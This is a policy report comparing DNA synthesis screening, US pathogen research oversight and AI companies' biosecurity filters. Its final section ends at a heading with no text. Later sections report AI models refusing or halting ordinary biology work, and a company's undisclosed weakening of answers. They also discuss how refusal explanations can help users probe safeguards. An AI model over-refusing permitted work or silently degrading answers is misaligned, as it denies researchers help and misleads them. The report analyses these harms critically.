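The 2010 US guidance set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides. Diggans and Leproust explain this as a compromise that covered gene-length orders and spared manufacturers of shorter DNA from having to screen orders. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported that IGSC members still used roughly that limit and that people were already questioning whether screening remained feasible and effective. In 2023 the US health department asked companies to begin screening sequences as short as 50 nucleotides within three years, and the White House policy of November 2026 uses the same figure.

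With a lower minimum length for screening, companies have to check many orders that used to be exempt, and the software has less evidence for judging each short sequence. Suppose a harmless gene differs from its dangerous relative at 2% of positions, scattered at random. The probability that a given stretch of 200 nucleotides is identical in both is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. For a stretch of 50, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Real tools also accept inexact matches, but the calculation shows why companies expected shorter limits to produce more false positives.

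Better methods can offset some of this. Diggans and Leproust proposed that software first work out which longer sequences the short pieces in an order could form, and screen those. SecureDNA tackles the problem directly by removing stretches shared with harmless organisms. Its flag rate of under 1% suggests that fine-grained matching doesn't have to overwhelm reviewers, although that result comes from the developers' own test.

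Wheeler and colleagues deliberately limited the Common Mechanism to sequences connected with regulated pathogens and toxins. They wanted to reduce ambiguity and false positives, and so persuade companies that don't screen to start. They acknowledge that the tool therefore covers only a fraction of the sequences that someone could misuse. By contrast, the US health department's 2023 guidance asked companies to look beyond listed organisms.

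A function-based list could produce more flags or fewer, depending on how many genes it adds and removes. The 2024 US framework already allowed removals but did not require them. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, companies could exempt sequences that met the formal definition of concern but posed no known risk.

Screening is difficult because scientists don't know what many genes do. Wheeler and colleagues say that many sequences in regulated pathogens are neither known to be harmless nor known to help cause disease. They expect such sequences to make up a very small fraction of orders, and let companies decide how far to investigate them based on their resources and tolerance for risk. Diggans and Leproust wanted governments to fund a shared database of how genes cause harm, which would reduce the number of uncertain sequences over time.

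How a tool defines a sequence of concern now seems to matter more than which program it uses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a blinded set of sequences to the developers of several screening tools. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements involved a single tool, and the researchers traced them to its definition of a sequence of concern or its matching method. These results don't predict the flag rate among real orders, where hazardous sequences are much rarer than in the test set.

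### The rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, screening is becoming a condition of federal research funding. The previous framework, issued in April 2024, also tied screening to funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that an executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement was more than a year late and takes full effect in October 2027.

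The main change is that the government will check whether suppliers do what they claim. Under the old system, as CITI Program explains, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards and test the screeners, and the health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of approved suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. That could reduce disagreements between screening tools, but an overly broad definition of a sequence of concern would affect every approved supplier at once.

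Several provisions make the consequences of a false positive more serious. Screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. Depending on the procedures NIST adopts, law enforcement could therefore have a record of a routine vaccine order even if the supplier later ships it. An institution can lose its funding over violations and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities may respond by adding internal checks that the policy doesn't require.

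Those checks would fall to staff who are already busy. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who supports the policy, expects it to create a great deal of work for biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a news report based on coverage in *Science*. In the same report, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy says NIST has much to do in a short time and with uncertain funding. If NIST falls behind, legitimate laboratories could face delays even before screening under the new system begins.

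The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories or companies that serve only them. Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening. One of them, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers and require audits, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in favour of legislation, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

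European rules are less settled. RAND reported in March 2026 that no law across the European Economic Area required screening, and that researchers were free to buy from companies that don't screen. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would require suppliers to assess whether customers have a legitimate need for "biotechnology products of concern". The Act was still a draft in July 2026. That month, Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required synthesis companies to screen their customers.

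That assessment includes the United Kingdom. To study how screening works in practice, the British science and technology department (DSIT) and RAND Europe have surveyed buyers of synthetic DNA. In a written answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), the minister Patrick Vallance said the department had invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to present its cost-benefit study.

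American rules may affect laboratories in other countries before their own governments act. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies will adopt US standards to keep access to American customers. Those companies' domestic customers could then face the same thresholds and the same false positives.

### What AI companies can copy

The most useful lesson for AI companies is not to refuse flagged requests automatically. A DNA company can use a sensitive screen because it follows up a flag by questioning the customer, whose answer can resolve a false alarm. An AI company could likewise ask a flagged user about the project, or let a biosafety officer approve a whole laboratory's work in advance. It could also copy the practice of listing what is harmless, much as Anthropic did in its August revision.

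Volume is the biggest obstacle to AI companies copying this human review. Reviewing 100 DNA orders a day worldwide would take 26 hours of staff time at 15.6 minutes each, or three to four people. Even at four hours each, it would take only about 50 people. Anthropic's two-stage filter flagged about 500 of every million queries. At that rate, a service with a hypothetical 100 million queries a day would have 50,000 flags to review. At 15.6 minutes each, that would take more than 1,600 people working eight-hour shifts. An AI company could use human review for appeals or for a small group of professional users, but would need a second model to handle most flags.

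Delay also matters less for a DNA order than for a chat. The DNA company keeps control throughout the review because the customer has nothing until the order ships, whereas an AI company can't take back an answer its model has given. A DNA order needs a delivery address and often comes from an institution the company can contact, while an AI company may know little more about a user than an email address.

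DNA orders are also much clearer to inspect than requests to an AI model. A sequence is the same however the customer words the order, and specialists can compare it with known genes. The meaning of a request to an AI model depends on its wording, the earlier conversation and any attached files. This probably helps explain why DNA screening tools agree so closely on NIST's test, while refusal rates for the same AI model can differ enormously between benchmarks.

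AI models that refuse legitimate requests can also make DNA screening more expensive. Acelas and colleagues had to exclude OpenAI's GPT-5, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet from their test of customer checks because the models frequently refused on biosecurity grounds.

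## Oversight of dual-use research: surveys and before-and-after studies

Governments restricted research on certain subjects long before AI companies began to filter it. Researchers have compared the science before and after American rules on dangerous pathogens took effect. These comparisons show much more about how the rules hindered research than about what harm they prevented.

### The select agent rules

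In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. The collection shipped them, and no law at the time prohibited acquiring them. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the American rules to this case. In 1996 Congress ordered a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. From 1997, laboratories that shipped or received them had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

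The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five, led to much stricter rules on select agents. The USA PATRIOT Act barred certain people from possessing them, including anyone under indictment for a serious crime. A 2002 bioterrorism law extended registration to every laboratory that held select agents and required a government background check on everyone with access to them. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

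These rules screen both topics and people. The list determines which work needs approval, and the background check determines who may do it. Most legitimate researchers can therefore continue, but compliance is a burden on all of them.

For years the same controls applied to every agent on the list, although some were far more dangerous than others. In 2009, a federal advisory board recommended that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk. After an executive order in 2010, a federal panel picked out 13 agents for extra security.

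### More papers, but fewer per dollar

In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a before-and-after study of the rules. They examined research on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover.

The researchers measured output by counting papers and authors each year, excluding review articles and other papers that the rules would not affect. Output rose markedly after the rules took effect. To measure efficiency, the researchers divided the number of papers by the research funding recorded in two databases of federal grants. The table shows the results that Morse reports and the cost per paper calculated from them.

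| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Output and cost per paper could both rise because funding for this research also grew after 2001. For example, if a field's funding grows from $1 million to $10 million and its output from 17 papers to 30, papers per million dollars fall from 17 to 3.

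CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), a university summary, describes the result as a roughly two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. That overstates the effect of the rules, because a paper on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became about 50% more expensive without any new regulation. Dividing by the control's increase gives about a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola.

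Even these lower figures may be too high. The control can remove trends that affected all of microbiology, such as universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, but not the effects of the new biodefence money, which went to research on likely weapons. A field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it on buildings, equipment and training long before any papers appear. Morse also points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories.

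Another reason for caution is that the cost of an anthrax paper rose more than twice as much as that of an Ebola paper, although researchers on both pathogens worked under the same rules. Anthrax may have had a larger funding surge, or the rules may have added little for Ebola laboratories because their security was already strict. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

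Several harms that critics predicted did not appear. According to CMU Portugal, there was no mass exodus of American scientists, and research did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions. The US Army collaborated with other organisations much more than before. But Dias and colleagues found that authors entered and left select agent research at a higher rate after 2002, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

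Joint papers between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for the part of anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. Restrictions on shipping dangerous samples probably did not directly cause that decrease, although scientists may have avoided the whole subject because of the rules.

### What scientists reported

Surveys can identify burdens that publication counts miss. Morse cites surveys that Sandia National Laboratories conducted in 2004 and 2005 among researchers working with select agents. More than 20% of respondents said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had used research funds to pay for required security upgrades. In 2006 the Stimson Center, a policy research organisation, found that the main complaints were about bureaucracy, tedious sample inventories, barriers to working with foreign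 colleagues, and the time and money spent on security.

Interviews give a better sense of the delays. Elizabeth Casman, who led the Carnegie Mellon study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists said the paperwork doubled the time their work took. Laboratories had to record exact volumes even when staff moved small amounts of a sample between containers. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, said getting access to the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months before they could even train in a less secure one. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier, whose body had gone to a German institute for study.

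Some of these delays came from rules other than the select agent rules. Hensley said the Army enforced its own additional regulations, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes government agencies adding stricter security programmes to the national requirements. A scientist filling in the forms may not know which rule requires them.

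Some of the losses may be permanent, because a destroyed collection of microbes could include strains that nobody can collect again. A count of papers per dollar would not include such losses. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, two microbiologists, suggested that many curators destroyed their collections instead of registering them. The government tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, but Morse gives no count of how many disappeared and notes that some may have been lost earlier because they lacked stable funding.

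Oversight also made researchers afraid of punishment. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could damage his hopes of a military career. In a later survey that Morse cites, many researchers worried that accidentally breaking a rule would harm their careers.

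In the same survey, 93.4% of the investigators who responded said that select agents should be regulated, and they considered the background check the most effective part of the rules. Hensley likewise accepted the regulations as "the price of doing business". However, people who left the field because of the rules were less likely to answer such surveys, and more than one prominent scientist had publicly announced that they would give up select agent research. Respondents could also support regulating plague or Ebola while objecting to other agents on the list or to some of the required forms.

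### Did the rules prevent harm?

Morse gives the most direct figures on security. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories submitted 727 reports of losses or accidental releases of select agents and no reports of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss during shipment in 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the package.

These figures are reassuring about laboratory security, but they don't measure the effect of the rules. There is no comparable earlier record because laboratories that merely held select agents did not have to register before the 2002 law. Many select agents also occur in nature, so someone with microbiological training could collect them without access to a registered laboratory. Morse acknowledges that the programme's effect on terrorism is hard to determine, even though he helped lead the committee that designed the original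 framework and worked for the CDC, which helps run the programme.

Critics can reasonably say that only the burden of the rules has been documented, but the rules may still have a benefit. Suppose they add $50 million a year to the cost of research, and an attack using stolen material would cause $1 billion in damage. The rules would pay for themselves if they prevented one such attack every 20 years. But if attacks happened at that rate without the rules, there would still be about a 70% chance of none in any seven-year period, so seven years without an attack is weak evidence about whether the rules work.

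Defenders of the rules can point to rising output, an influx of new scientists and the support of most researchers surveyed. Rising output is weaker evidence than it seems, because funding also surged, and the same money might have produced many more papers without the rules.

Comparing countries could help separate the two effects. Germany did not introduce new biosecurity legislation after 2001. It relied on existing safety laws, including one that required scientists to have certain qualifications and a licence to work with dangerous pathogens. German research on anthrax and Ebola could serve as a second control, although differences in funding would complicate the comparison. The available evidence suggests that the rules slowed research and made it more expensive, but it does not support a precise estimate of how much.

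### The 2014 funding pause

The select agent rules made research harder, but in October 2014 the US government stopped some research by pausing funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause applied to experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals.

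When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that it had halted 21 projects. NIH had since exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The original category therefore covered almost twice as many projects as officials kept on hold. It was so broad partly because "mammals" includes laboratory mice, so it could cover research that adapted the MERS virus to mice in order to test vaccines and drugs.

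Agencies could exempt research that was urgently needed to protect public health or national security, so the exemptions don't prove that ten of the 21 projects were false positives. An exempted project might have been as risky as one that remained paused. The exemptions also don't show that the other 11 projects were dangerous, since a harmless project might not have been urgent.

### The 2025 order and tuberculosis research

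The next pause covered many more pathogens. On 5 May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to stop "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later, in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, NIH told grant holders to look for such work in their own laboratories. In June, NIH published instructions for carrying out the order, *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research in Accordance with the Executive Order* (2025).

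NIH asked staff at its infectious disease institute to identify projects that could fall under the order's definition. The staff made a list, then removed projects they judged not to be dangerous. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had done this "inappropriately". Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

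That order removed the second stage of the review, the closer check that two-stage AI filters make after a broad first pass. NIH was to pause every project on its first list, regardless of the experts' view.

Tuberculosis research was especially affected. Treatment Action Group (2025), an HIV and tuberculosis activist organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 that NIH suspended. A letter from Memoli to the White House listed another 172 awards for potential suspension. The group also cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the suspensions although NIH reviewers considered them safe. Those studies make up about a quarter of the suspended awards, and reviewers may also have cleared suspended projects on other diseases.

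Twelve of the tuberculosis awards were flagged under a clause about making a pathogen resistant to useful treatments. Treatment Action Group says most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some of the studies were meant to weaken the bacterium. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, and drug resistance already makes it harder to treat, so stopping this research harms people's health as well as wasting scientists' time.

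The account comes from a group that advocates for the affected research, and NIH's position has some logic. The order called for a pause on work that might be dangerous, even if experts had not confirmed that it was. By that standard, suspending projects that reviewers considered safe was deliberate over-blocking rather than classifier error. A brief pause also does less harm than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it.

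This justification weakens as the pause goes on. In July 2026, more than a year after the order, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that flagged projects would remain paused until the agency had new procedures. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that the pause had also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen.

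The American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, including biosafety and biosecurity groups, objecting to the suspensions (ASM, 2025). The society said the suspensions covered research "long recognized as essential to public health" and would leave the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

### The policy of July 2026

The permanent replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It replaces the main federal policies on dual-use research issued since 2012 but leaves the select agent rules in force. It uses a list of seven outcomes instead of a fixed list of pathogens. These outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent.

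The policy divides research with biological agents into three groups:

- **Prohibited research** seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could have serious consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund it.
- **Potentially dangerous research** could lead to one of the outcomes and have similar consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an independent federal board has reviewed it to make sure that it doesn't belong in the prohibited group.
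- **Other research** needs no review by the board, although scientists must keep checking whether their work has moved into one of the first two groups.

This resembles the two-threshold rule from medicine. The policy places the lower threshold at a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous outcome, as judged by people with relevant expertise. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't meet this threshold. If reviewers apply that definition carefully, it could exclude many of the projects that NIH paused in 2025.

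But the clause on resistance to treatment is almost unchanged, so research on drug-resistant tuberculosis could still be flagged. That will depend largely on whether reviewers think a slow-spreading, treatable disease could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy calls for weighing potential benefits, such as new medicines, against those consequences, but doesn't explain how.

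Even some supporters of tighter oversight worry about this vagueness. According to 虎嗅网, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter rules on high-risk pathogen research, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, saying it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

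Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defends the prohibition by arguing that such research can endanger American lives. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he says it fulfils a promise to provide strong and transparent oversight. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products.

The penalties give institutions a reason to flag too many projects. A scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either of the first two groups, and an official at the institution must certify the application. After a violation, the institution can lose its current federal funding and be barred from life sciences funds for up to five years. The penalties for breaking the new DNA screening rules are similar. Flagging a harmless project carries no penalty, but the scientist and an internal committee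 of at least five members must then prepare a risk-benefit analysis, followed by a full assessment and safety plan if an agency is considering the proposal. The federal board should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The policy allows faster reviews for emergencies and national security but sets out no way for a scientist to appeal.

The policy's deadlines leave it unclear when the paused projects will be processed. One passage gives agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, but another allows 180 days for agency guidance, until mid-January 2027. NIH has said that it can process the flagged projects once the guidance and the review board are in place.

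NIH has also proposed extending its laboratory safety guidelines, which now cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, to all biohazards. The draft in NIH (2026), open for comment until 19 October, would remove "red tape for low-risk research". Oversight could therefore widen without adding work for everyone, but whether the overall burden falls will depend on how much research qualifies as low-risk.

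The July policy could eventually produce better data on screening errors than earlier pauses did. The federal board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which could show how many flagged projects it cleared. The board may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the proposals that scientists declared free of dangerous research, and use it to estimate how many dangerous proposals the scientists missed. If ten of 10,000 such proposals were dangerous, an audit of 2,500 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them.

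## Researchers' accounts and the means of appeal

Scientists have described what they were trying to do when they were blocked, and what they lost as a result, in blog posts, bug reports and forum threads. Refusal rates don't measure either of these. Most of the accounts are about products from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some scientists have also tried to get the decision reversed.

### Six accounts of blocked work

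The most carefully documented case is a small experiment described in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked six AI models for a literature review on how a soap-like compound helps remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes microbes easier to detect by sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five models answered, including Anthropic's older Opus 5, and Quick marked their reports between 60% and 85%. Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests, so the refusal cost two cents, while the cheapest complete answer, from the open-weight model DeepSeek, cost four cents.

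The direct loss was small, because in the Claude app the request would by default have gone to Opus 5, whose report scored 75%. The researchers also complain that the filter is erratic. They report that within a single week an Opus model refused basic questions about DNA but freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses. They conclude that anyone whose field the classifier flags as risky needs a backup model for long tasks.

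An interrupted job can set a researcher back more than a refused question. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a biomedical academic describes leaving OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to work overnight before a deadline in August. Codex stopped and displayed a notice that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access, OpenAI's exemption programme. When the academic asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed, the same notice appeared. The academic lost a night's help and was thinking of cancelling a subscription held for about three years, having reported essentially the same problem a year earlier. The post doesn't describe the task, so readers can't judge whether OpenAI had any reason to block it.

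Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes two shorter complaints from the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Mike Famulare, of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the filter switched nearly every session to a weaker model at the first message, including one session where that message was only "hello!".

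These two blocks probably had different causes. The flag on "cancer" was probably deliberate over-blocking, given how broad the launch filter was. Famulare's case was an error, since no sensible policy would block a greeting. Because the blocking affected almost every session on one account, something other than the greeting, such as stored information, may have set off the filter. Neither scientist mentions a specific loss beyond being moved to a weaker model.

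Complaints about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, were more numerous but less detailed. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, summarising The Register's reporting, counts more than 30 in April 2026 on the GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Some came from people doing computational structural biology, which uses computers to study the shapes of molecules. Others concerned ordinary programming, cybersecurity teaching and prompts in Russian, so the figure can't be used as a count of blocked biologists.

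LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware as saying of bioengineering with leading AI models in May 2026, "my daily experience is one of frustration". The quotation does not specify a task or model. Boyle helped create *BioSecBench-Refusal* and so is not a disinterested witness, but the benchmark's results support the complaint for the strictest systems.

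### What the accounts can and can't establish

These accounts describe harms that a refusal rate doesn't measure. In the Codex thread, a diabetes researcher complains that GPT-6 Astra runs an extra check on every turn of a conversation, which takes time even when the model answers. Another user couldn't get a finished manuscript proofread.

The researchers' accounts also suggest who is affected most. A virologist in Taiwan wrote in the thread that OpenAI blocked a question about acidity in infected cells. The virologist's university has no institutional account and cannot afford one, so researchers there pay for personal accounts, which don't qualify for Trusted Access. An immunology PhD student in the United States had the same difficulty and described being "limited for half of my work". The academic who started the thread argued that scientists in Brazil and elsewhere already have less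 access to computing, software and laboratory supplies, and that broad filters add another barrier.

Another user, csernab, reported in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* being blocked when debugging code and summarising results. The user believed that Trusted Access was either limited to the United States or hard for individuals to get. OpenAI's application does require a verifiable affiliation with an organisation and authority to apply on its behalf.

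The accounts can't establish how common false positives are, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post. Thirty complaints could come from 30 wrongful blocks or, if one blocked user in a thousand complains, from 30,000. Most of the accounts are also impossible to check, because forum users are often anonymous and few publish the full request. Constantinides and Quick published their exact prompt, models and costs, so anyone can repeat their test. But it covered one task, and Quick was the only grader.

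### Routes open to a blocked researcher

OpenAI and Anthropic both handle reports of a mistaken block separately from appeals against an account ban. OpenAI describes reports of mistaken blocks in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Anthropic covers single blocks in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and bans on a separate help page.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
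|---|---|---|
| **Report a mistaken block** | Thumbs-down button, or a message to support if the filter repeatedly blocks a benign request | Feedback button, or a feedback command in Claude Code |
| **Ask for human review of a block** | Support accepts the details but doesn't promise that a person will review the request | No promise of review |
| **Contest an account ban** | Appeal to OpenAI | Form that goes to the Safeguards team |
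| **Apply for an exemption** | Trusted Access, for approved organisations | Life Sciences Verification Program, for organisations |
| **Stated response time** | None | None, and replies are slower than usual |

Reporting a block may not help the person who reports it. OpenAI warns that feedback "does not immediately remove account-level checks". When csernab asked for a solution, OpenAI's support staff replied with a link to the Trusted Access application. In June, Anthropic directed API customers, who build its models into their own software, to an appeal form for mistakenly flagged requests. But the linked help page describes forms only for banned accounts and paused organisations, plus an email address for contesting warnings.

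Bans have more serious consequences, and one user's experience suggests they may come with little explanation. In *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, snipemanmike reports that OpenAI closed their account after a biology question and denied an appeal. OpenAI's support staff replied on the forum that the team had already reviewed the case and wouldn't reconsider, but they gave no public reason. The user's profession is unknown, as is whether the question caused the ban.

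Some blocks have no remedy. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can assign each user an identifying code, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole company. If OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks that person's code completely, and it states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A biologist blocked by mistake may therefore be able to appeal only to the developer, who can't reverse the decision.

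The table combines figures on ban appeals from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and two later editions, the most recent being *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last column divides successful appeals by all appeals in the same period, although some decisions may concern appeals from an earlier period.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
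|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The figures cover bans for every reason, including opening an account from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, so they don't give a success rate for biologists. The rise from 3% to 11% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned almost eight times as many accounts, or that its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

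### How these routes compare with a working appeal

To challenge a block effectively, a researcher needs to know that it happened and why. A person must then reconsider the decision by a set deadline, and someone independent must be able to check the result. If the block was a mistake, the company should correct the classifier so that other researchers don't have to appeal the same mistake.

Both companies do best at telling users when screening has affected a response. OpenAI displays a message when it withholds an answer, and states that a notice about extra checks doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. Anthropic's apps show a notice when they switch to another model, and label the answer with that model's name.

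Companies give much less detail about why a request was refused. OpenAI's notice gives only the broad subject. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's API returns a category such as "bio" and a short explanation, or neither if the refusal fits no named category. A researcher told that a request "could enable biological harm" still doesn't know whether the problem was the question, an attached file or an earlier part of the conversation.

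AI companies seem to reserve human review mainly for bans. Anthropic's Safeguards team offers to investigate when people think their account was wrongly closed, but the company's help pages describe no similar review for a single block. The Taiwanese virologist complained of reaching only an automated assistant at OpenAI's help centre, which repeatedly advised applying for Trusted Access.

Volume may explain part of this, but large companies could afford to review many appeals. In the test described earlier, human screeners needed 15.6 minutes to check a DNA customer. At that rate, reviewing all 398,000 ban appeals would take Anthropic about 103,000 hours over six months, or the work of roughly 115 full-time staff. Appeals against individual blocks would add to this, though a company could limit them to repeated blocks or blocks that interrupt professional work.

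Neither company commits to a reply deadline in its help pages. But according to OpenAI's developer guide, an organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests after a warning usually has seven days before it loses access. The help pages also don't describe a second review by anyone outside the team that made the decision. DNA companies, by contrast, can ask a customer for a biosafety approval, which adds the judgement of someone outside both the company and the research team.

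Anthropic has the clearest record of correcting a classifier. Its August revision of Fable 5's filter, about two months after launch, helped people who had never complained as well as those who had. But a correction to one model may not protect users of another. Opus 5 rarely interferes with biology, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, has classifiers similar to Fable 5's because Anthropic considers it more capable. That change may explain why Opus 5.5 refused Constantinides and Quick's question, which Opus 5 answered.

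### The dispute over giving reasons

A company that explains in detail why it blocked a request may help malicious users evade its safeguards, because someone who learns which sentence set off the filter can change that sentence and try again.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it weakened the model's answers to some requests that could help competitors develop advanced AI models, and it did not tell users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it reversed the policy within days after widespread criticism. It explained in its June statement that visible safeguards "can be probed", whereas hidden ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Making the safeguards visible would therefore cause more false positives for a time, but the company still called secrecy "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have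 ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting these requests altogether.

This argument is stronger than a general appeal to security because, if it is right, openness harms some of the legitimate users it is supposed to help. Anthropic did not publish how many more false positives it expected, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect.

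Hidden interference also makes each false positive worse. A researcher who sees a refusal can use another tool, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it. Soroush Fadaeimanesh, replying to Anthropic's statement, pointed out that silent interference had made it impossible to know whether test results were comparable. If a hidden error harms legitimate users more than twice as much as a visible one, they are better off with a visible filter even if it wrongly flags twice as many requests as a hidden one.

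The risk of evasion also depends on how much the company reveals. Someone asking about a pathogen already knows the subject is biology, so naming the category reveals almost nothing. A classifier's exact score, or the passage that raised the score, would be far more useful to an attacker. The companies already accept some of this risk, since OpenAI advises blocked users to narrow their requests and Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* gave general advice on avoiding false alarms.

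A company can also correct a mistake without explaining it. A reviewer could read the request, reverse the block and tell the researcher only the outcome. The company could give fuller reasons, perhaps through a biosafety officer, to people whose identity and institution it has checked. The danger of evasion is therefore a good reason to keep scores and specific triggers secret, but a weak reason to deny human review.

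### Why appeals undercount false positives

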